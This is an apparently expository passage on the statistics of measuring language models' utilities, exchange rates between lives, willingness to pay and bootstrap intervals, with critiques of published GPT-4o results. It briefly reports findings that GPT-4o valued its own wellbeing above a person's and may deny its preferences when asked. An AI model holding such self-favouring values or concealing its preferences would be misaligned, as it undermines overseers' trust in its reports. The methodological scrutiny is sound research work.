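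Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, also fixes the endpoints of the utility scale. He multiplies each option's expected utility by a sensitivity parameter α before applying softmax, so α corresponds to 1/σ. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, α is 2 for model A and 8 for models B and C.

Helzner's results show how much data this separation requires. In his first model, the decision-maker chooses between options with unstated chances, so its beliefs about those chances are also unknown. Simulated data gave a good estimate of α but little information about beliefs and utilities, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. He then added choices between lotteries with stated chances, which in theory is enough to determine the utilities. But with the same total number of choices, the intervals around the utilities narrowed by less than 1%.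 His design doesn't concentrate questions near each outcome's crossing point, where answers are most informative, and he leaves the search for more informative lotteries to future work.

He also applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At several sampling temperatures, each model decided which insurance claims to prioritize and chose between bets on urns with partly unknown contents. He found a structured difference in α in two of the four combinations of model and task, but the data did not support one in the other two.

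He compares α only within one design and does not rank the two models by how rational they are. Choices depend only on the product of α and the differences in expected utility, so α has meaning only relative to the endpoints. If we replace the low endpoint in fit A with the asteroid impact at −20, the scale from 0 to 1 covers 22 of the original units, and α rises from 2 to 22 without any change in the model's answers. Comparing α between two models requires the same endpoints for both, and it still assumes that the distance between those endpoints is equally large for each.

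## Computing exchange rates and checking what cancels

An exchange rate is the amount of one good that a fitted utility function values the same as a given amount of another. If a model values three kayaks and one horse equally, the rate is three kayaks per horse. Two models have no common unit of utility, even when lotteries measure each model's utilities perfectly, but kayaks per horse means the same thing for every model. Exchange rates therefore seem like the safest quantity to compare, and researchers have used them to make striking claims about how models value different people.

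### From utilities to a rate

Mazeika and colleagues choose a set of goods, such as lives saved in different countries, and a set of quantities, and write one outcome for each combination. They fit a utility to every outcome in the usual way, so the fit treats 10 lives in Japan and 100 lives in Japan as unrelated items. Then, for each good, they draw a curve through the utilities of its quantities:

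U(N) = a ln N + b

The intercept b is the utility of a single unit, because ln 1 is zero. The slope a is how strongly utility rises with quantity. Each doubling adds the same amount, a × ln 2, so going from 1 life to 2 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200.

To find how many units of X are worth M units of Y, we set the two utilities equal:

a_X ln N + b_X = a_Y ln M + b_Y

If both goods have the same slope a, and M is 1, the solution is

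N = e^((b_Y − b_X)/a)

With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept that is 0.35 higher for Y, one Y is worth e^0.7, or 2.0, units of X.

The researchers report that the curve often fits very well, and they drop any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. For the remaining goods, they combine the two directions (how many X per Y, and how many Y per X) into one reciprocal rate. They express every good relative to a single pivot, such as Japan in their chart of nationalities.

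A critic who re-ran the researchers' released code objected to fitting the utilities first and the curve second. Some fitted utilities were out of order, with $600,000 above $800,000, although in the critic's experience models answer such questions correctly when asked directly. The critic suggested building the curve into the utility fit, which would leave far fewer parameters to estimate. One of the researchers replied online that fitting separate utilities let them check whether the curve holds, and that asking about every pair often put the sums of money in the right order. Fitting in two stages does allow that check, but errors in the first stage carry over into the slopes, which strongly affect the exchange rates.

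### Why the shift and the scale cancel

Take a model's fitted utilities, multiply them all by a positive number c and add a number s. The curve for each good becomes

c(a ln N + b) + s = (ca) ln N + (cb + s)

so the slope is now ca and the intercept is cb + s. In the equation for equal utility, s appears on both sides and drops out, and c multiplies everything that remains:

c(a_X ln N + b_X) = c(a_Y ln M + b_Y)

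Dividing by c gives back the original equation, so N is the same. This holds whether or not the slopes are equal.

Choice noise cancels too, if every comparison has the same amount of it. Suppose the model in the example has a noise scale of 1, and a second model has the same preferences and a noise scale of 0.25. If the fit fixes the noise scale at 1, the second model's slope is 2 instead of 0.5, and its intercept difference is 1.4 instead of 0.35. The exchange rate is e^(1.4/2), which is still 2.0.

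The true exchange rate depends only on how the model orders outcomes. If two units of X and one unit of Y have equal utility, they still have equal utility after any transformation that preserves that order. The rate is the quantity of X at which the model switches from preferring one unit of Y to preferring X. But researchers seldom observe that point. They read it off fitted curves, whose position depends on the slopes, the noise and the quantities in the study.

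### Models that barely respond to quantity

The formula for the rate divides by the slope, so a small slope turns a small difference in intercepts into a large rate. The table uses the same intercept difference, 0.12, in every row.

| Slope | Utility added by doubling the quantity | Units of X per unit of Y | Rate if the slope is 0.01 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 1.82 | 1.88 |
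| 0.1 | 0.07 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 11 | 20 |

In every row, the model prefers one Y to one X by the same amount. Suppose the utilities are standardized and each outcome has normal noise with a σ of 0.3, which is roughly what GPT-4o's average confidence implies. The model then picks one Y over one X 61% of the time. With a slope of 0.05, it picks saving 1,000 of X over saving one X only 79% of the time. A rate of 11 to 1 in such a model comes from a slight preference for Y and near-indifference to numbers, but someone who saw only the rate would think the model valued Y enormously.

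The last column shows how sensitive the large rates are to small errors in the slope. An error of 0.01 changes the rate by less than 1% when the slope is 0.5, but nearly doubles it when the slope is 0.05. An interval for the rate would show this sensitivity, though ratios with a denominator near zero need special methods, which the next section covers.

Insensitive models also distort averages. Mazeika and colleagues sometimes average rates across models with a geometric mean. If five models have the same intercept difference, but four have a slope of 0.5 and the fifth has a slope of 0.05, the geometric mean is 1.96, although four of the rates are 1.27.

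The squared-error filter doesn't catch flat curves because it measures how far the utilities lie from the curve, not whether the curve rises.

| | Good P | Good Q |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Mean squared error | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Share of variation that quantity explains | 97% | 27% |
| Result of the filter | Dropped | Kept |

The filter removes P, whose utilities follow quantity almost perfectly, and keeps Q, whose utilities are mostly scatter. If Q's utilities lay closer to the curve, with an error of 0.03, even a horizontal line that ignored quantity would pass the filter, with an error of about 0.047.

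The filter also depends on the unit of utility, so the unit does not cancel completely. If we halve all of a model's utilities, its exchange rates stay the same but every squared error falls to a quarter, and P passes with 0.015. In the study of lives saved from terminal illness, the list also contained sums of money, which one of the researchers described as a measuring stick, and nearly all of them ranked at the bottom. If the researchers standardized over the whole list, as their results suggest, the gap between money and lives would have taken up much of the scale. The utilities of the lives would then have been closer together, and every curve for lives would have passed the filter more easily.

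A better filter would use the share of variation explained by quantity, which doesn't depend on the unit, and would also require a minimum slope relative to its error. Publishing the slope beside each rate, or how often the model picks one Y over one X, would let readers see which of the two numbers in the formula produced the rate.

### Comparisons across goods may be noisier

The proof that noise cancels assumed that every comparison is equally noisy. This is doubtful for exchange rates, because the data mix two kinds of question. Choosing between saving one person and saving two from the same country requires only counting, while choosing between one person from Japan and two from Brazil requires weighing a number against a nationality.

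Suppose a model picks 2X over 1X 95% of the time, and 1Y over 1X 70% of the time. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.85. If the noise is logistic and equal in both comparisons, these are also the utility gaps. Doubling X adds 2.94, and replacing one X with one Y adds 0.85, which is 29% of a doubling. One Y is therefore worth 2^0.29, or 1.22, units of X.

If comparisons across goods are instead four times as noisy, the log-odds of 0.85 come from a gap four times as wide, 3.39. That is 1.15 times the gap for a doubling, so one Y is worth 2^1.15, or about 2.2, units of X. The answers to the two questions are the same as before, so we can't use them to determine which rate is right.

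A third question, which asks the model to choose between 2X and 1Y, can distinguish these cases. If the noise is the same everywhere, 2X has a higher utility than 1Y by 2.94 − 0.85 = 2.10, and the model should pick 2X 89% of the time. If the noise is four times as large in comparisons across goods, 1Y has the higher utility by 0.44. Dividing by 4 gives log-odds of 0.11 in favor of 1Y, so the model should pick 2X 47% of the time.

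| Noise across goods, relative to noise within a good | Value of 1Y in units of X | Predicted share picking 2X over 1Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.49 | 65% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 47% |
| 8 | 4.9 | 38% |

A Thurstonian fit with a separate σ for each outcome can't absorb a difference in noise between comparisons across goods and comparisons within a good. In that model, the variance of the noise in a comparison is the sum of the two outcomes' variances. The variances for 1X against 1Y and 2X against 2Y therefore add up to the same total as those for 1X against 2X and 1Y against 2Y, because each total includes each of the four outcomes once. Whatever the σs are, the two kinds of comparison have the same average variance. If real comparisons across goods are noisier, the fit has to misrepresent something, and the slopes and intercepts shift to compensate.

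Economists have met the same problem in human choices. Standard models assume that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the two options' utilities, a property called simple scalability. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out that an inconsistent choice may also mean that two options are hard to compare, as with health insurance plans that differ in cost, doctors and covered services. Suppose someone picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Under simple scalability, A and C are further apart than either neighbouring pair, so this person should pick A over C at least 90% of the time. But someone who ranks A over B over C could choose this way if they find A and C hard to compare.

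The model that picks 2X over 1Y 47% of the time fails in the same way. It slightly prefers 1Y to 2X and picks 2X over 1X 95% of the time, so it should pick 1Y over 1X at least 95% of the time. It does so only 70% of the time.

Si also warns about pooled data. In an earlier experiment on snacks, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58% favoured M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% favoured KitKat over Fruit Snacks. A group of people with fixed but different tastes could produce these shares even if no one found any comparison hard. In both experiments that Si re-examined, one on snacks and one on the similarity of images, differences between people alone explained the violations well.

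Pooling a language model's answers over several wordings creates the same ambiguity. Suppose a model chooses between 1Y and 1X, and then between 1Y and 2X. With half the wordings it picks Y both times, with 30% it picks X both times, and with the other 20% it picks 1Y over 1X but 2X over 1Y. The pooled answers favour 1Y over 1X 70% of the time and split evenly between 1Y and 2X, which implies a rate of 2X per Y. But with 80% of the wordings, the model's choice doesn't change between one and two units of X. Studies of people rarely have enough answers from each person to rule this out. With a language model, a researcher can repeat each wording as often as needed and fit the wordings separately.

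In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility and number saved have a near-perfect rank correlation. This suggests that comparisons within a good are much easier for the paper's seven models than comparisons between goods, but the order of fitted utilities doesn't show how often a model would contradict that order when asked directly. If a model never picks fewer lives over more, its answers within a good contain no noise and the best-fitting slope is infinite, so the slope reported depends on the software. With half a count added to each side, 20 identical answers to "2X or 1X" give a rate of 1.17 in the example, and 200 give 1.10. As the slope grows, the rate approaches 1 regardless of what the model would really trade.

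The critic of the two-stage fit also proposed filling in every "more against fewer" comparison as a certain win for the larger number. This would put the quantities in the right order, but it would also steepen every slope by an amount unrelated to how the model trades one good for another, and so push the exchange rates towards 1.

The remedy is to estimate the rate only from questions that compare one good with the other. In the example, the log-odds of picking 1Y over 1X are 0.85. Against 2X, they are −2.10 if the noise is the same within and across goods, and 0.11 if it is four times as large across goods. A straight line in ln N through the two points crosses zero at N = 1.22 in the first case and N = 2.2 in the second. The noise level in these comparisons doesn't affect the crossing point, because it divides both log-odds equally and cancels. Questions within a good are still useful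 as a separate check that the model's choices respond to quantity.

### Slopes that differ between goods

If two goods have different slopes, there is no single exchange rate. Solving the equation for equal utility in full gives

N = M^(a_Y/a_X) × e^((b_Y − b_X)/a_X)

When the slopes are equal, the exponent of M is 1 and N is proportional to M. Otherwise the exchange rate changes with the quantity. For example, X might have a slope of 0.5 and Y a slope of 0.25, with Y's intercept 0.35 higher.

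| Units of Y | Units of X with the same utility | Units of X per unit of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 |

The headline result could be that this model values Y twice as much as X, or X five times as much as Y, depending on whether we ask about one unit of Y or a hundred.

The rate also depends on the direction in which it is computed. One Y is worth 2.0 X, but one X is worth 0.25 Y, which implies 4.1 X per Y. Mazeika and colleagues state that their combined rates are reciprocal, but don't give the formula. If it is a geometric mean, the reported rate would be 2.9 X per Y. The curves give that rate only at about half a unit of Y, which isn't a possible quantity when the units are lives.

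Combined rates don't chain either. If we add a third good, Z, with a slope of 1 and an intercept 0.2 above X's, the geometric means make one Y worth 1.45 Z and one Z worth 1.35 X. Multiplying these gives 1.96 X per Y, but the direct rate is 2.9. So unless the slopes are close to equal, we can't reliably work out the rate between Nigeria and the United States from a chart that shows every country relative to Japan.

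A researcher can avoid all of this by stating the quantity with the rate, for example "one Y is worth 2.0 X, and 100 Y are worth 20 X". Comparisons between models should use the same quantities. Fitting a common slope for all goods would give a single rate, but it assumes that the slopes are equal, so the researcher should first test whether a common slope fits nearly as well as separate ones.

### The switching range of a deterministic model

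If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, its utility gaps can't be measured, as the section on separation explains, but its exchange rates can, because they depend only on where its choice flips. Suppose a model always picks one Y over one, two or three units of X, and always picks four or more units of X over one Y. Its exchange rate is between 3 and 4 units of X per Y, and more samples of the same questions can't narrow that range.

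The halving search that works for lotteries also finds this range quickly. If the switch lies somewhere between 1 and 1,024 units, ten rounds narrow it to two neighbouring whole numbers. The steps work as follows:

1. Ask about a small and a large quantity of X, to confirm that the model picks Y against the small one and X against the large one.
2. Ask about a quantity between them, in both orders.
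3. If both orders give the same answer, replace the matching end of the range and repeat.
4. If the two orders disagree, find the switching point for each order separately and report the range that covers both.
5. Repeat the search for 10 and 100 units of Y, to see whether the rate depends on the quantity.

GPT-4o's choices between a car and a sum of money, described earlier, illustrate the fourth step. They place the car's value between $1,000 and $10,000, a tenfold range. A curve fitted to them might give a figure such as $3,200, but the choices don't support that precision.

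Ranges can be compared between models without a noise scale, a normalization or a logarithmic curve. If one model switches between 3 and 4 and another between 8 and 9, they value the two goods differently, at least under that wording. If the ranges are 3 to 9 and 5 to 6, the answers are consistent with the same rate.

### GPT-4o's published rates and the replies

The most disputed exchange rates concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues reported in February 2025 that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also reported that it ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and those in China above those in the United States. In a separate comparison of religions, they reported a rate of roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. They then compared quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) given to particular individuals,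 and concluded that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They describe these results as morally concerning biases, and note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

The critic who re-ran the code thought GPT-4o might be answering a different question. The prompt describes the options as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. It doesn't state that choosing one group means the other group dies. A model could read the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. When the critic asked GPT-4o-mini why it had chosen $30 over saving a stranger from terminal illness, its explanation mentioned the tangible benefit of the money but didn't indicate that the stranger would die as a result.

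The critic therefore added the missing outcome to each option, so that the option to save 600 Christians also included the deaths of 500 Muslims, and vice versa. The table shows GPT-4o's rates.

| Rate | Published | Critic, original wording | Critic, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | About 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | Chart only | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | About 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
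| Atheist lives per Muslim life | Chart only | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After the rewording, the groups stayed in the same order but the exchange rates were smaller. The critic doubted that the remaining differences could be distinguished from equal treatment, given the noise. A change in scale can't explain the drop, because the scale cancels out of the rates. Either GPT-4o responded more strongly to the numbers when the prompt spelled out the deaths, which would raise the slope, or its utilities depended less on the group, which would bring the intercepts closer together. We can't tell which from the rates alone, but we could from the slopes and intercepts.

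One of the researchers replied that they had meant the options to be news about the world, relative to what the model assumes by default. On this view, saying that the options exclude each other changes the states of the world they describe, so different utilities are unsurprising. The critic answered that the published claims then don't mean what they appear to mean. For example, news that an American has been saved from malaria is partly bad news, because it suggests that malaria has reached the United States. A model could like this news less than the same news from Nigeria without valuing American lives less. The researcher responded that the study asked about terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, and that the phrase "who would otherwise die" makes the choice clearly exclusive. The critic pointed out that the code for the published chart appeared to load results from prompts without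 that phrase. The researcher had said earlier that adding the phrase barely changed the size of the utilities.

The researcher and the critic did not settle the matter. The researcher is right that a preference between pieces of news is still a preference, and that the rates were nearly identical from run to run. But repeating a run only checks for sampling error, and the critic's objection is about wording. The replication is also limited, since it is one person's work, covers only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and gives no uncertainty intervals. Even so, the exchange rate fell from about 6 to 1.7 after a change that should not matter under the original interpretation, which is good evidence that "10 to 1" is not a stable property of GPT-4o.

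A second critic questioned whether the fit justifies the phrase "willing to trade off 10 lives". Most people would take it to mean that GPT-4o would recommend such a trade in military advice, use such a multiplier in comparing charities, or accept more deaths among American workers if it ran a company. One could test each of these by simulating the situation and changing only the nationalities. One-letter answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about any of them. A researcher defended studying hypothetical choices, arguing that a person's stated hostility towards a country would also be worrying, even without evidence that the person would act on it. That is a reasonable defence of the measurement, but it supports a narrower claim than the one about trading lives.

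In the same exchange, one of the researchers said that letting models reason before answering brings the rates much closer to 1, and that the paper would soon include this result. The version that Mazeika and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025 doesn't include it, so there are no figures to assess. Some readers concluded that the whole effect disappears in reasoning models, but the researcher said only that the rates move much closer to 1. If that is correct, reasoning changes more than the consistency of the answers, because a uniform change in consistency wouldn't change the rates. A large difference in rates between a model that reasons and one that doesn't could then come mostly from the reasoning, rather than from other differences between the models.

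### Rates in later models

In October 2025, a writer applied a similar method to models that were current at the time. The results differed widely between models.

| Model | Reported rates |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 white lives per Black life, 18 per South Asian life |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | About 20 white lives per non-white life, other groups nearly equal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Almost the same pattern as GPT-5 |
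| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Almost the same pattern as GPT-5 |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | Roughly equal across race and sex |

All the models favoured women over men, some only slightly. The preference was strongest in GPT-5 Mini, which valued one woman about as much as 4.35 men. The writer believed that xAI had made Grok 4 Fast egalitarian on purpose, because the result matched the views of its owner, Elon Musk. A reader suggested instead that training a model to ignore the emotional tone of descriptions would have the same effect. Grok's exchange rates would also be close to 1 if its utility rose very steeply with the number of people, even if it preferred some groups to others.

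Flat curves are a less likely explanation for GPT-5's pattern. Dividing by a small slope would also have magnified chance differences among the other groups, and those groups came out nearly equal. The curve for white lives could still have been much flatter than the rest, and publishing each group's slope would show whether it was.

In the same comparison, the wording of the immigration labels had an effect that is hard to reconcile with a value placed on lives. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable category and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable, although the two labels refer to largely the same people. An exchange rate between these two categories measures the model's response to wording. Its responses to other labels, such as names of religions or nationalities, may also depend partly on wording, and the fit cannot separate that effect from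 the value placed on the people.

The largest rate in the comparison came from the same model, which valued undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as much as agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. With equal slopes, that rate implies an intercept difference of almost nine times the slope, equivalent to about thirteen doublings in the number of people. Unless the questions included quantities that far apart, the figure comes from extending the logarithmic curves well beyond the data. A safer and still striking claim would be that the model prefers saving one undocumented immigrant to saving the largest tested number of ICE agents.

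### Willingness to pay

Economists often use money as the second good. The willingness to pay for a feature is the price increase that exactly offsets its benefit. Reusens and colleagues measured it in February 2026 by having language models book hotel rooms for a user. Each of 240 questions offered two rooms that differed in view, floor, access to a club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and a price between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. They then fitted a random-utility model with logistic noise, in which the utility of a room is a weighted sum of its features. The willingness to pay for a harbour view is

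willingness to pay = −β_view / β_price

where each β is the weight on that feature. If the view has a weight of 0.8 and each Hong Kong dollar has a weight of −0.002, the view is worth HK$400. A model with the same preferences and half the noise has weights of 1.6 and −0.004, and the answer is again HK$400. The researchers standardize the features before fitting, so both weights have to go back to their original units before the division.

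The price weight is a divisor, like the slope in an exchange rate between lives, so a weight close to zero inflates the result. If the weight were −0.0002, the view would be worth HK$4,000, more than the most expensive room in the study. If the weight were positive, the formula would give a negative value for a feature the model likes. Reusens and colleagues found positive price weights in some of the smaller models they tried, along with poor fits and a tendency to pick the first room regardless of its features. They excluded Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Haiku for these reasons. Checks on fit and sign are more useful than a fixed limit on squared error because they don't depend on the unit of utility, but they don't catch a price weight that is negative and close to zero.

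Another advantage of the hotel design is that price and comfort usually vary together in the same question, so the weights on both come from similar comparisons. The rates between nationalities, by contrast, combine easy questions about quantity with hard questions about kind. However, the hotel utility is linear in price, which assumes that an extra HK$400 matters as much at HK$1,600 a night as at HK$2,800.

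The three models that passed, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, generally showed a higher willingness to pay than guests in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel, with systematic differences for particular features. Reusens and colleagues treat the human figures as a reference point, not as the right answer. A weak response to price would raise every willingness-to-pay estimate, because the price weight is in every denominator, so it helps to check the individual weights before concluding that a model places a high value on the features themselves.

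The estimates also rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying or included past choices of expensive rooms, and fell when it described a student on a budget or included past choices of cheap ones. A good travel assistant should respond this way. Each estimate of willingness to pay is therefore specific to a model and a user, and a comparison between two models has to give both the same description of the user. If the prompt doesn't describe the user, the models may respond as if to different users.

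## Putting confidence intervals on utilities and exchange rates

Asking the same questions again would give somewhat different utilities and exchange rates. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. This range is harder to compute for utilities because the researcher estimates their zero point and unit from the same answers, and harder still for exchange rates because they are ratios.

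### The bootstrap

The bootstrap takes the data from one study, resamples them many times and repeats the whole analysis on each version. For utilities, the steps are:

1. Choose a unit to resample, such as the single answer, the prompt wording or the pair of outcomes.
2. Draw units at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some units will appear several times and others not at all.
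3. Refit all the utilities to this new dataset, called a replicate.
4. Normalize the replicate with its own zero point and unit.
5. Compute the quantity of interest, such as a utility gap or an exchange rate.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few thousand times, sort the results, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to measure which sources AI agents favour when they select items. In each of 10,000 replicates, the researchers drew whole user requests, kept every comparison from those requests, refitted the model and recentred the ratings.

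### Normalizing inside every replicate

Skipping step 4 gives an interval for the wrong quantity. Suppose model A from the earlier examples, with utilities 0, 1 and 2, answers each of its three pairs 20 times. The high outcome has a standardized utility of 1.22. The standard error of that figure is about 0.15 if we standardize each replicate separately, but about 0.34 if we divide every replicate by the standard deviation of the original fit.

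The difference comes from the overall scale. By chance, Model A's answers are more consistent in some replicates than in others, which stretches or shrinks all the gaps between utilities together. Standardizing removes this variation only if each replicate is standardized with its own standard deviation. The 0.34 is correct for a utility with the noise fixed at 1, expressed in different units.

A fitting program may start from random utilities, and since the data don't determine the zero point, each replicate can end up with a different mean. Without recentring, the interval partly reflects the random starting values, which have nothing to do with the model's answers.

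Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 in every replicate gives both outcomes intervals of zero width and moves their uncertainty to the outcomes in between. In the example, the middle outcome's utility is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.18. Which outcome is worst may differ between replicates, so step 4 has to identify it again each time.

### When one outcome is the zero point

Many studies set one outcome's utility to zero, or express every exchange rate relative to one good, as Mazeika and colleagues do with Japan. The reference then appears to have no error, and its error is added to every other outcome's. If the errors are independent, a reference included in few questions can therefore widen every other outcome's interval.

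| Outcome | Error of its own | Utility with r set to 0 | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| y | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.32 |

The gap between the utilities of x and y is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.14. Its interval, 0.22 to 0.78, excludes zero, even though the separate intervals for x and y, 0.38 to 1.62 and 0.88 to 2.12, overlap. The error in r shifts both utilities by the same amount, so it cancels from the gap. A reader who had only the last column and treated the two errors as independent would compute a standard error of 0.45 for the gap.

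Choosing a better-measured reference helps, but readers may still want gaps that the researcher didn't report. David Firth and Renée de Menezes proposed quasi-variances for this purpose. Each outcome, including the reference, gets its own quasi-variance, chosen so that the quasi-variances of any two outcomes add up to approximately the variance of the gap between them. In the example, they are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. The match is exact for three outcomes but approximate for more, so the researcher should report the largest discrepancy. If a chart of exchange rates relative to Japan included quasi-variances, a reader could compare Nigeria with the United States directly.

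Five hundred outcomes have 124,750 pairwise utility gaps, so if each gap has its own 95% interval, about 6,200 of the intervals will miss the true value. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) widens its intervals so that all of them contain their true values at once 95% of the time. It uses the bootstrap to estimate how the errors vary and correlate, simulates many sets of errors from a normal distribution, and records the largest standardized error in each set. The 95th percentile of those maxima replaces the usual 1.96. The order of two items counts as resolved only if the widened interval for their gap excludes zero. A study needs intervals like these if it ranks all its outcomes, but not if it asks about a single gap chosen in advance.

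### What to resample

A bootstrap interval covers only the kinds of variation that the researcher resampled.

| Unit resampled | What stays fixed | Claim the interval supports |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each prompt | Wordings, pairs and outcomes | Asking the same questions again would give a similar result |
| Prompt wordings | Pairs and outcomes | Other wordings of the same kind would give a similar result |
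| Pairs | Outcomes, and usually wordings | The result doesn't depend on which pairs the study happened to ask about |
| Outcomes | The way the researchers write outcomes | Another list written in the same way would give a similar result |

*AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that convert documents to HTML, states these limits. Its bootstrap draws 1,113 blocks of pages 2,000 times and refits a Bradley–Terry ranking each time, but it holds fixed the predictions of a statistical model that stands in for the judge. It therefore doesn't account for variation from sampling the judge again or generating new outputs from the competing models, or for any systematic bias. The paper warns that even when a model ranks first in every replicate, this is only a resampling frequency and does not make its first place certain.

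Resampling answers takes little compute and suits claims about one model under one prompt. Researchers should resample answers separately for each order of the options. *How AI Systems Think About Education* asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about each pair ten times, five in each order, and 1,018 pairs came out at exactly 50%. If the model answered "A" all ten times for such a pair, resampling all ten answers together makes the share choosing each option vary with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Resampling five from each order gives 50% every time, which matches how the model behaves.

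Suppose the log-odds of x over y average 1 across wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a study uses ten wordings.

| Answers per wording | Standard error from resampling answers only | Standard error including variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.13 |

Collecting more answers per wording soon stops helping, and an interval based only on answers narrows around an estimate that would change with different wordings. Resampling wordings works poorly when there are very few. Three wordings give only ten distinct resamples, so it is better to report the three results side by side.

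The format of the questions can matter more than the wording. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel, simulating 30 participants per model in each condition. When the model Kimi K2.5 rated each outcome in a separate prompt, its fitted scale was 3.1 points larger for gains than for losses. When it rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to −0.7. Resampling simulated participants can measure variation within one format, but it doesn't account for differences between formats, such as this change of sign.

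Resampling pairs treats each one as separate evidence, which makes the intervals too narrow if groups of pairs share material. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared four models' research proposals in 200 contexts, and the six pairs in each context were all built from the same four proposals. Resampling whole contexts instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. The largest increase was for GLM-5, whose interval width rose from 0.245 to 0.311. The four models ranked in the same order in every replicate under both methods, so the choice of method affected only claims about size.

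A study of outcomes can group its pairs by topic or by the template that produced the sentences. If the study includes every possible pair, there is no selection of pairs to account for, but resampling them still shows how much the fit depends on a few pairs that are inconsistent with the rest. Resampling pairs is also the natural choice for models sampled at temperature zero, because their repeated answers hardly vary.

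Confidence intervals for claims about a whole category should treat outcomes as the sampling unit. The education study reports that GPT-5.1 gave the highest priority to the emotional side of learning, because the 12 scenarios on that theme won 60% of their comparisons on average, against 58% for the 18 scenarios on the next theme. In a nearly perfect ranking of 144 scenarios, win rates are spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, so the average of 12 scenarios drawn at random has a standard error of about 8 points. The real standard error is probably smaller, because the researcher wrote a favourable, a neutral and an unfavourable version of each principle. Even so, a gap of 2 points is weak evidence about which theme comes first, and repeating the questions more times would not change that.

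Resampling outcomes with replacement creates duplicates, and no study has data on a choice between an outcome and its copy. One solution is to refit the utilities on random halves of the list, drawn without replacement. For averages and similar quantities, the results vary across halves about as much as they would across new lists of the full length. Each half needs its own normalization, since removing an extreme outcome such as an asteroid impact can change the standard deviation a great deal.

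*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of tasks can affect which model ranks first. It resampled the tasks in a test suite, and one model came first in 52% of replicates and its closest rival in 42%. With a single task removed, the figures were 27% and 67%.

### Pairs chosen adaptively

Mazeika and colleagues use the fitted utilities to choose which pairs to ask about next. A bootstrap on the final dataset treats those pairs as fixed, even though rerunning the study would produce different early answers and therefore different pairs.

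For a given set of recorded answers, the best-fitting utilities are the same whether the researcher picked the pairs beforehand or as the answers came in, because the likelihood is the same. A Bayesian posterior is also the same if the selection used only the recorded answers. But picking pairs as the answers come in can change how the estimates behave over repeated studies. If two outcomes look close by chance, the researcher asks about them again and corrects the error, but if they look far apart by chance, the researcher tends not to ask again and the error stays.

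The simulation behind a valid confidence interval has to repeat the selection of pairs too. The researcher treats the fitted utilities as the truth, simulates answers to a random first set of pairs, lets the procedure choose the next pairs from those answers, and continues to the final fit. This takes computing time but no new questions to the language model. It is simpler to add a fixed set of randomly chosen pairs and base the intervals on those, though this loses some precision.

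### Resampling two models together

A confidence interval for the difference between two models should use the same sampled units for both models in each replicate. When *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) compares two systems on a benchmark, it draws one set of question pairs per replicate and scores both systems on it.

Resampling the same wordings and pairs for both models matters because an unusual wording or pair often shifts both models' estimates in the same direction, and the shared part of the shift cancels from the difference. Suppose a utility gap has a standard error of 0.2 in each model and the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps is then 0.18, whereas resampling the models separately would give 0.28. Shared resampling requires both models to have answered the same questions, which adaptive selection doesn't ensure.

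Both models should use the same resampled wordings, pairs and outcomes in each replicate. Single answers should be drawn independently for each model within those shared units, because the seventh answer from one model has no connection to the seventh answer from the other. Each model's utilities also need to be normalized separately in every replicate.

### When all the answers agree

As the section on separation noted, resampling 20 identical answers always returns 20 identical answers, so with half a count added to each side, both ends of the interval are 3.7.

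The failure is common in consistent models. Model B from the first section has a true gap of 4 between neighbouring outcomes and gives 20 identical answers in about 70% of studies. In all of those studies the interval would have zero width and miss the true gap, so the nominal 95% interval would contain the true gap at most about 30% of the time.

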